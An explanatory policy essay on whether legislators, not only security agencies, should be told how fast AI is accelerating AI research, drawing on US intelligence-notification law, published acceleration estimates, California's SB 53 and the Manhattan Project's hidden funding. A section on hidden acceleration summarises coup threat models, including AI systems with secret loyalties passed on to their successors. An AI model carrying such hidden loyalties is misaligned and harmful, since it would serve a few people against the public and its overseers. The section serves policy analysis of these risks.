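# Whether legislatures should be briefed on the AI acceleration that security agencies are told about

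## What AI developers tell security agencies and what legislatures must be told

AI acceleration is the speed-up of AI research and development that happens when AI systems do part of the work. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, see it first because they use new models in their own research, often before release. This practice is usually called internal deployment. These developers also tell security agencies, meaning the executive's intelligence, signals and defence bodies, things about their unreleased systems that the public does not know, which can include how much AI is speeding up their research. The question of whether legislators should also be told is about who decides how a government responds. It is also a legal question in the United States, where the members of Congress who wrote the relevant law were thinking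 of spying and secret operations, not reports from private companies.

A disclosure of acceleration could contain several different things. The simplest is a measured speed-up. A developer might report, hypothetically, that its researchers now do in one month what took them three months a year ago. The share of research that AI systems do is a separate quantity. If AI takes over half of the work and people still do the other half at the old pace, one after the other, the whole project runs at most twice as fast, however quick the AI is. A developer could also describe what an unreleased model can do, such as finding flaws in widely used software, or the methods behind it, such as training techniques.

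A leak of the methods could do more harm than a leak of the speed-up figure, because a foreign government may be able to use the methods to reproduce the result. It cannot copy anything from the figure alone, though it may spend more on its own programme once it knows that such a speed-up is possible.

### Who could hear it

The possible audiences for the information range from the executive alone, known as executive-only disclosure, to the general public. American practice has steps in between. The narrowest are forms of limited notification, which means telling a few named legislators instead of a whole committee.

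| Audience | Members of Congress who know | Basis in American law |
|---|---|---|
| Executive only | 0 | The default where no duty to report applies |
| Gang of Four | 4 | Custom |
| Gang of Eight | 8 | Statute, for covert action |
| Full intelligence committees | about 48 | Statute, for intelligence activities |
| All members | 535 with a vote | No general duty in the intelligence statutes |
| The public | 535, and some 340 million other people | No general duty in the intelligence statutes |

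The House and the Senate each have a committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, and the chair and senior minority member of each make up the Gang of Four. In the Congress of 2025–2026 these are Rick Crawford and Jim Himes, whom the House Intelligence Committee lists as its chairman and ranking member, and Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner. The Gang of Eight adds the Speaker, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders. LegiList's *Intelligence (Permanent Select) Committee* counts 27 members on the full House committee, and Ballotpedia's *United States Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* lists 21 on the Senate committee, apparently including nonvoting ex officio senators. These counts exclude staff, who matter for a technical subject because a legislator who can bring no expert to a briefing on AI research may not know what to ask.

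### The duty to inform Congress

*General congressional oversight provisions*, section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, says the President must keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of American intelligence activities, including significant ones that are still only planned. The President can proceed without the committees' consent. Officials may not read the statute as permission to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure of secrets.

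Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, requires the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved in intelligence activities to report those activities to the committees, and to hand over material about them when either committee asks. Both duties apply only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". According to *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013), a report by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, legislators meant this wide-looking exception for "extremely rare circumstances". Their examples were operational details of military deployments and extraordinarily sensitive diplomatic contacts.

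The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that an internal directive, ICD 112, lets each agency decide which of its activities are reportable. An agency generally has 14 days to notify the committees after deciding that an activity is reportable. The directive's examples include activities likely to have a major impact on national security interests and new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones.

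Stricter rules apply to covert action, which is government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, requires the President to authorize each covert action in a finding, a determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing, though in an emergency the President has up to 48 hours after the decision to write it. It cannot approve something that has already happened or authorize a breach of the Constitution or any statute. The committees normally receive the finding before the action begins. Under section 3094, agencies may not spend money on a covert action until a finding exists.

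### The Gang of Eight and the Gang of Four

Under section 3093 of the U.S. Code, the President may limit access to a finding to the Gang of Eight, and any other congressional leaders the President chooses to add, after determining that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The President must give written reasons for the limit and provide each committee's chair with a signed copy of the finding. The President must also tell the other committee members that a limited notification has taken place and give them a general description of it. Within 180 days, the President must either give all committee members access to the finding or send the eight a new statement of reasons. The text sets no limit on the number of such renewals. A President who tells nobody in advance must inform the full committees afterwards "in a timely fashion"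 and explain the delay. The 180-day rule and the requirement to provide a general description date from 2010.

Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure in 1980, after President Jimmy Carter kept the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran secret from the intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) recounts that most committee members accepted Carter's reasons, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, did not. He suggested telling a smaller number in future "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight to decide when to tell the full committees, under procedures that the committees would write. The committees' rules do not appear to contain such procedures, and members of Congress have said that whatever procedures exist do so because the executive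 branch insisted on them.

The eight cannot veto a covert action, but they can object to the President in person. Over time, they can also press their colleagues not to refill the CIA's contingency reserve, which usually provides the first money for a covert action. Supporters of the procedure consider these powers enough. Critics answer that the eight cannot use them well when they cannot prepare. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reprints Representative Jane Harman's 2006 complaint that members in such briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with committee colleagues.

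The Gang of Four has no basis in statute or in either committee's rules. Its briefings are generally oral. The practice is older than the committees, and since 1980 it has mostly concerned sensitive activities other than covert action, chiefly programmes for collecting intelligence. Officials who defend it rely on the "due regard" clause of section 3092. The Congressional Research Service cites James Clapper and Leon Panetta, who both did so when the Senate was considering their appointments as Director of National Intelligence and CIA director. Some critics call the practice unlawful because no statute provides for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials sometimes also brief the Gang of Eight on sensitive matters other than covert action, although the statute does not provide for that.

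No statute clearly forbids the Gang of Four or the Gang of Eight from telling the rest of their committees what they have heard. Members usually keep silent by convention, though committee leaders have occasionally shared the information.

### Whether a company's report triggers these duties

Suppose a developer tells the NSA, unasked, that its newest model has tripled the pace of its research. Whether the NSA must tell Congress depends on the phrase "intelligence activity", which Congress never fully defined. Under section 3091 of the U.S. Code, the phrase "includes" covert actions and financial intelligence activities, but the section leaves open what else it includes.

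The best argument for a duty to inform Congress is based on what the agency does with a developer's report. The U.S. Code (2018) lists the NSA as part of the intelligence community, and the duty in section 3092 covers anything that is an agency's responsibility, that the agency engages in, or that is carried out for it or on its behalf. The developer's research meets none of these tests because the developer does it for its own purposes, and volunteering a report is also the company's own act. But once NSA analysts study the report, work out what it means for American codes or foreign rivals, and advise the White House on it, they are doing what could reasonably be called intelligence work. The argument is stronger if the agency asked for the report or agreed with the developer on a series of them, because the developer is then acting partly on the agency's behalf.

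The report's subject matter, however, suggests that it is not intelligence. Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress defined intelligence as foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Foreign intelligence is information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, which does not include an American company's account of its own laboratory. Counterintelligence, in the words of the U.S. Code, covers information and activities "to protect against espionage" and other hostile acts by foreigners. That would include an NSA effort to guard the developer's models against foreign thieves, but not a speed-up figure.

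On the most likely reading, then, the report alone triggers no duty to notify the committees, but some of the things an agency does with it would. If the NSA used the unreleased model to intercept signals in a new way, the directive's example of new collection techniques suggests it should notify them. The committees would then learn about the technique, but not necessarily that the model came from a laboratory working at three times its former pace.

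When CIA director David Petraeus resigned over an extramarital affair in 2012, the congressional intelligence committees received no notice before the public announcement. The affair was not an intelligence activity, but the FBI inquiry that uncovered it had begun with a possible intrusion into Petraeus's email account, which could have compromised national intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, considered the matter operationally sensitive and afterward called for an investigation into why the FBI had not notified the committees.

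A company's report fits the definition of covert action even less well, because it is not a government activity and is not meant to influence conditions abroad. Congress also excluded activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, and that exclusion would cover an agency's mere receipt of the report. If the President ordered an agency to use the unreleased model for something like secret sabotage of a foreign computing centre, that would need a finding. The finding would have to indicate that an outside party was involved if the developer took a significant part. Officials could still dispute whether the operation was covert action, since traditional military activities are exempt, and the armed services and appropriations committees, not the intelligence committees, oversee the Defense Department's sensitive operations. Such disputes do happen, and the Federation of American Scientists,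 in *covert action*, described an apparent discrepancy in the public record over whether the CIA's detention and interrogation programme had been covert action.

If the report is neither an intelligence activity nor a covert action, sections 3091 to 3093 impose no duty to tell any legislator. The compromises in those sections don't apply either, so the President owes nobody written reasons, no 180-day period begins, and the rest of the committee is owed no general description. The executive may still brief the Gang of Four or anyone else as a courtesy. A report to a civilian body, such as the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is even further outside these statutes, and much of what developers hand over under the unpublished testing framework of 2026 may fall into this category. Congress's control of spending does not fill the gap. Agencies may spend intelligence funds only on activities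 that Congress has authorized, but listening to a developer who volunteers information costs almost nothing, so it need not appear in the budget.

The committees can investigate for themselves. The 1976 resolution that established the Senate Intelligence Committee gives it jurisdiction over the NSA's intelligence activities and lets it subpoena witnesses and documents. The resolution does not limit that power to officials, so the committee could try to summon the developer. However, it can only demand a document if it has some idea that the document exists. The committee may also vote to make information public, subject to a special procedure if the information is classified. Sections 3091 to 3093 do not prevent a developer from offering legislators the same briefing it gives the NSA.

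### Deep and shallow secrets

Legal theorists call a secret deep if outsiders do not suspect that it exists, and shallow if they know that someone is withholding something but not what it is. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction in 1988 for dealings between private parties. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance faces a shallow secret, and can ask what happened there. If she does not suspect that there was a meeting, the secret is deep and she has no reason to ask.

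The legal scholar David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, adapted the idea to governments. A state has many officials and many outsiders, so the same secret can be deep to some people and shallow to others. Pozen therefore treats depth as a continuum and proposes measuring it by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people know, how much they know, and when they learn it.

The simplest of these measures is how many people know. Every additional person may leak the secret, but may also object to it. A less obvious measure is what sorts of people know, which Pozen illustrates with an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. While only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret stays among people of similar training and outlook. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers are told, they may try to stop the plot, because their job is to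 enforce the law. For Pozen, then, the group of people who know does not always have to be large, but it does have to be diverse. On that view, telling four legislators instead of none matters more than just adding four people, because it brings in both chambers and, as a rule, both parties.

How much people know about a secret depends on how it is described. During the Second World War, everyone assumed that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed at an atomic bomb. Similarly, it is public knowledge that AI developers use AI in their own research, but if one developer's pace had tripled since the spring, that could be a very deep secret. Pozen's test for timing is whether outsiders learn of a secret while they can still influence the policy. By that test, an assassination plot is still a deep secret if the public learns of it the day after the killing.

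The other committee members learn from the general description in section 3093 that there is a finding they have not seen. This turns a deep secret into a shallow one without revealing the operation. Pozen favours rules of this kind, under which the executive discloses the types of action it takes and its legal authority for them but keeps the particulars secret. No one has to give the committee members a similar description of a developer's report that falls outside the statutes.

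### The two positions

The case for telling only the executive rests mainly on leaks, counterintelligence and speed. Each additional person briefed is someone a foreign intelligence service could recruit, bug or overhear, and leaked information could help a rival catch up. Pozen describes a theory that the odds of disclosure rise "not linearly but geometrically" once a secret crosses to another branch. He finds the theory not implausible, though he knew of no evidence offered for it. Consultation could also delay the executive when it has to act within days to protect a developer's models or repair a weakness that one of them has found. Officials who deliberate in private can change their minds and draw on experts more freely. Developers volunteer the information, and they may volunteer less if they expect their trade secrets to reach several dozen politicians and their staff.

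Supporters of briefing legislators argue that if AI research is speeding up, a government may have to decide whether to restrict it, pay for it or use it in war, and voters elected a legislature to authorize such choices. Legislators cannot write a law or vote on a budget to deal with something they have never heard of. Supporters also argue that a small group that alone knows what an unreleased model can do could use its advantage over everyone else in the state for personal or partisan ends, or to break the law, while nobody outside is in a position to object. According to Pozen, even honest officials make worse decisions in a closed circle because they overlook facts and reinforce one another's biases. Pozen regards Congress as the natural body to stand in for the public because its members answer to voters, need the information for their legislative work and have the means to question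 what officials tell them.

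## Reports that AI is speeding up AI research

In 2026, developers published enough about AI acceleration for a legislator to follow it roughly without a secret briefing. Most of the figures come from Anthropic. They measure different things, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence for the most important figure.

### What developers have published

In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it alongside measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic says it published the measurements to give the public and governments a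 better view of what happens inside the company.

By the same arithmetic that limits a half share to a doubling of the pace, Claude's 26% share would make the work as a whole at most about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads some work that nobody would otherwise have done. The same caveats apply to the share of code that Claude writes, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June. The results on research judgment from that set of figures are more telling. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of what to do next matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

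In a risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The most detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

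METR tracked progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

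METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear right answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result may not carry over to messier work. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

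Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

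About seven weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The October finding rests on measurements, while he was speaking in an interview and the newspaper gives no speed-up figure. Both statements could be true if AI contributed a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed down, or if things changed during the autumn. A legislator with only the two public statements can't tell which explanation is right.

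OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December also released curves of their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. The curves show how fast models are improving at that stage, but not how much of the improvement is due to AI. They also leave out the later training that teaches models to write code or solve scientific problems.

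### What only insiders can see

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A congressional committee could use that table to decide what to request.

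*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August risk report with a private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not clearly false, but an official who had read the private version would have known that the company was close to a threshold it had set itself.

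Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company considers this threshold met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's part in that research is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

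People outside AI companies, who can study only released models, can measure progress but can't easily explain it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so the acceleration may not have come from AI doing research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

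Security agencies could know more than METR was allowed to publish. A developer could show them the redacted evidence, the scores of models still in training, or its training methods. There does not appear to be any public record of whether a developer has done so, and the terms of the federal framework for reviewing unreleased models are not public either. In Pozen's terms, Anthropic's acceleration is a fairly shallow secret, but the same speed-up could be a deep secret at a developer that published nothing and let no evaluators in.

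### California's reports on internal use

California already requires large AI developers to report some risks to the executive branch first. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, a large developer is one that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, which is part of the governor's administration, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.

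These summaries cover catastrophic risk, not the pace of research. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. A tripling of research speed would not meet that definition by itself. A developer might mention it anyway, because companies treat automated research as a source of risk in their own reports, but the act leaves that to the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal deployments developers should disclose.

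The office must provide a confidential channel for the summaries and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The act also exempts the summaries from California's public records law.

Under the act as passed in 2025, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report, starting from 1 January 2027. The report contains anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents, such as harm from a model that has escaped control, and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers have 15 days to report these incidents to the office. The office and the state's attorney general may also forward individual incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature. The provision on forwarding does not mention the quarterly summaries, and the annual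 report does not have to cover them.

By December 2026, a developer on the standard schedule would have sent the office about three summaries, and the legislature's first annual report was not yet due. Legislators might never learn through the act's channels about a speed-up that appeared in a summary but caused no incident. The contents of the summaries are a shallow secret by design. Legislators wrote the law that requires the summaries, so they know the summaries exist and can question the office about them at a hearing.

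The office may not learn much either. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that it receives summaries instead of the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. The act also doesn't specify which changes to an internal system require an update between reports. Passing the same documents to a legislature would give legislators the company's conclusions but little means of checking them.

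### Proposals for wider disclosure

Other laws and bills differ in how directly they inform the legislature. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires quarterly summaries about internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and makes them register, which helps the state work out who should be reporting. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would give Congress annual updates. According to Kwon and Casper, however, the bill can only be enforced once a developer releases a system outside the company, so a model used purely for internal research could escape it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI law covers internal deployment at all. The main difficulty is an exception for systems that a company develops and uses solely for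 scientific research.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could report measures such as scores on benchmarks of AI research ability, the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models, how long those models run without human steering, the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees can use the models. The public would get high-level summaries, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the sensitive details, sometimes before the public got anything.

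This scheme has no separate tier for legislators. One of its main justifications is that policymakers cannot make informed recommendations without knowing how companies use their models internally. This is at least as true of the legislators who vote on AI laws as of the officials who apply them. A legislative committee could also receive the detailed version if it had secure facilities and staff who could read it.

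### Hidden acceleration and the seizure of power

The most serious argument against keeping acceleration within a small circle is that someone in the circle could use it to take power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this case at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument starts from the fact that anyone who seizes power illegally has normally needed many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails.

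AI systems that could do this work would remove much of that obstacle, because the people controlling them would need fewer human accomplices. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry in particular about systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret. A secret loyalty would be hard to detect, and older models could pass it on to newer ones they help train.

Acceleration matters to the argument because it could leave such abilities with very few people. Companies often use their new models internally with fewer restrictions than customers face. If those models speed up research, the leading developer can extend its lead over competitors. For a time, a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to systems far more capable than anything available to the courts, the police or a rival company. Secrecy prolongs that period because nobody else knows they are behind.

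Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, described a similar route in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Stix and colleagues argue that automating AI research creates a "winner takes all" dynamic and gives companies a reason to withhold their best systems from customers. A rapid internal increase in capability could then let a company accumulate power unnoticed and unrestrained, and could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

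The two works differ on whom to tell. Stix and colleagues want developers to share information about internal systems with selected recipients, including cleared staff and "relevant government agencies", before using those systems. Their recommendation doesn't name legislators. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments oversee the leading AI projects more closely and build up technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Including the legislature fits their argument better than relying on the executive alone, since they fear that heads of state and military officials, among others, might attempt a coup. Telling security agencies may be enough if the danger comes from a company's leaders, but if it comes from the executive, executive-only disclosure informs the potential plotters and leaves out one of the bodies that could resist them.

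The argument is a forecast, and several of its steps could fail. Faster software research may not quickly give anyone control over physical force. A lead of a few months may be too short to use, and other developers may be closer behind than they appear. Legislators would also be more likely to detect a plot by finding out who can use the strongest internal models, under what restrictions, and who reviews changes to their training than by learning the speed-up figure. The case for briefing them on the pace of research is that they would know when those questions had become urgent.

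### Doubts about the figures and about sharing them

Critics of early briefings can fairly point out that there is no agreed way to measure acceleration. Anthropic reported that staff using one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, became on average four times as productive, but estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress through such gains would take an increase in productivity about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, arguing that if productivity means how fast each person works, people working about five times as fast would be enough to double progress. A fourfold gain would therefore leave Anthropic close to doubling its pace by Redwood's estimate but far from it by its own. The post's title also suggests some doubt about the fourfold figure.

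Many such figures come from staff surveys, which have known problems. METR (2026) explains in a survey of AI use that people may report large gains in speed partly because AI lets them do extra tasks that were not worth doing before, in which case their useful output grows by less. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

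AI's effect on speed is also hard to measure in experiments. METR's trial in early 2025 found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its new data very weak evidence of how much. Lower pay had changed who took part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once were hard to time.

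The speed-up may also be modest. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October, and the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, 1.1, would hardly justify an emergency briefing. But the executive faces the same uncertainty when it receives these figures. Disagreement over the numbers is a good reason to present a range, explain the method and have an expert in the room, but it doesn't justify briefing only one branch of government.

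The worry about helping rivals is more convincing. Anthropic gave it as the reason for redacting METR's evidence. Charnock and colleagues add that if a developer revealed it had shifted a lot of computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to automate their own research faster. Anthropic still let METR publish its main conclusions about the pace, so it seems to have considered the headline figure safe enough to release but the supporting evidence sensitive.

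A confidential briefing could give legislators the figure at little extra risk if it was already public or nearly so. The evidence is more sensitive, but legislators need at least some of it to judge whether the figure is right. For most purposes, a committee could probably make do with the level of access METR has, seeing a summary of the evidence but not the training methods.

### An illustration of what delay hides

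If a developer's research ran at three times its former pace from 1 January to 1 July, it would make 3 × 6 = 18 months of progress at the old pace. Legislators who were told nothing until 1 July, and assumed that the pace had not changed, would expect six months of progress and so underestimate the total by 12 months.

The example assumes that the pace triples on the first day and stays there. If it rose steadily to triple over the six months, the average would be double, and the silence would cover 12 months of progress at the old pace. If it started at triple and kept rising, the figure would be more than 18 months. The example also assumes that the factor of three applies to progress as a whole, including slow steps such as training a large model, and that each advance takes no more work than the last. It also assumes that legislators learn nothing from product releases or published figures,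 which was not true of Anthropic in 2026.

Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, so six months is a realistic length of time for a model to stay inside a company. A threefold acceleration is at the high end of what METR thought possible for Anthropic. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters estimated how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The median probability was 20.5% among AI experts and 18% among skilled general forecasters.

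The table uses the same multiplication to show, for each delay in existing and proposed reporting rules, how long the progress made during that delay would have taken at the old pace.

| Delay | Rule with a delay of this length | At 1.4 times the old pace | At 2 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | An agency's usual deadline for notifying the intelligence committees | 20 days | 28 days | 42 days |
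| 3 months | SB 53 summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | 4.2 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 180 days (about 6 months) | Limited notification of a covert action, before renewal | 8.4 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | Updates to Congress under the proposed federal bill | 16.8 months | 24 months | 36 months |

As AI research speeds up, more progress can happen before a report is due, even if the deadline seemed prompt when lawmakers chose it. Lawmakers could address this by tying reports to events as well as dates. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores at every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

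## The atomic bomb project and Congress, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is an extreme case of a legislature paying for something hardly any of its members knew about. President Franklin Roosevelt approved the full-scale effort on 28 December 1942, and it eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's short history. In February 1944, about fourteen months after he approved it, officials first told congressional leaders what the money was for. Even the yearly updates in the proposed federal AI bill would involve a shorter wait than those fourteen months.

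### Paying for the bomb

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, expected Congress to fund the atomic bomb project from the start. In *Present Status and Future Program* (1942), he recommended that the President's estimates to Congress in early 1943 include at least $315 million for it. The government could ask Congress for money without telling it what the money would buy. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, explained that the funds had come from the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and from a heading called "Expediting Production", which he supervised himself.

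The reporter Catie Edmondson described the arrangement in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. At first, officials diverted money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944, fearing that Germany was moving faster, they wanted more money than they could divert, so they asked congressional leaders for $800 million. The money went into the military spending bill under "expediting production", which the accompanying report described as giving the armed forces modern equipment. Edmondson searched the record of the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the item.

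The historian Barton Bernstein wrote that her newspaper article on the subject contained errors and presented as new what historians had long known. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes him at length. But Patterson's memorandum, written at the time, confirms what the budget headings were and that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had spoken to House leaders.

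### The seven who knew

In February 1944, Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed the Senate party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and two senior members for military appropriations, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. That made seven of the 531 members of Congress, drawn from both chambers and both parties, much like the later Gang of Eight.

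The legislators were in a poor position to question what they heard. One senator got a telephone call an hour before the meeting and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never come across the word "fission" before, and Rayburn had never heard of Bush. Edmondson thinks that Marshall's reputation did much to persuade the House leaders.

By Edmondson's account, the officials also asked the leaders to hide the money and to discourage questions and debate among their colleagues. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said after the war that the leaders had told other members that the spending items were part of the war effort and should not be questioned. The seven leaders gave the executive political cover, but there is little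 sign that they supervised the project.

### Members who asked questions

Other members knew that a secret project existed. Patterson and Marshall had mentioned it "in a general way" to House appropriators in closed sessions. In February 1945, Patterson told a House subcommittee that the project was extremely secret, that the President had ordered it and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object. About 120,000 people were working at the sites, and members heard rumours of waste from their constituents. In Pozen's terms, the project's existence was by then a shallow secret in Congress, but its purpose was still a deep secret.

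Senator Harry Truman was one of the members who noticed. According to the U.S. Senate, he chaired a committee created in March 1941 to investigate the defence programme. Truman asked Stimson about the money going to "Expediting Production". Stimson replied that the information was classified, and Truman dropped the matter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The committee later decided to visit the Army's plutonium production site near Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused. Truman did not receive a full account until he became President in April 1945.

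Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, was harder to put off. He toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste, and grew suspicious when the Army would not let him into Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. On 24 February 1945, Patterson and Groves met with Engel and two of his colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project, and reproached Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out what the department was spending public money on, and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

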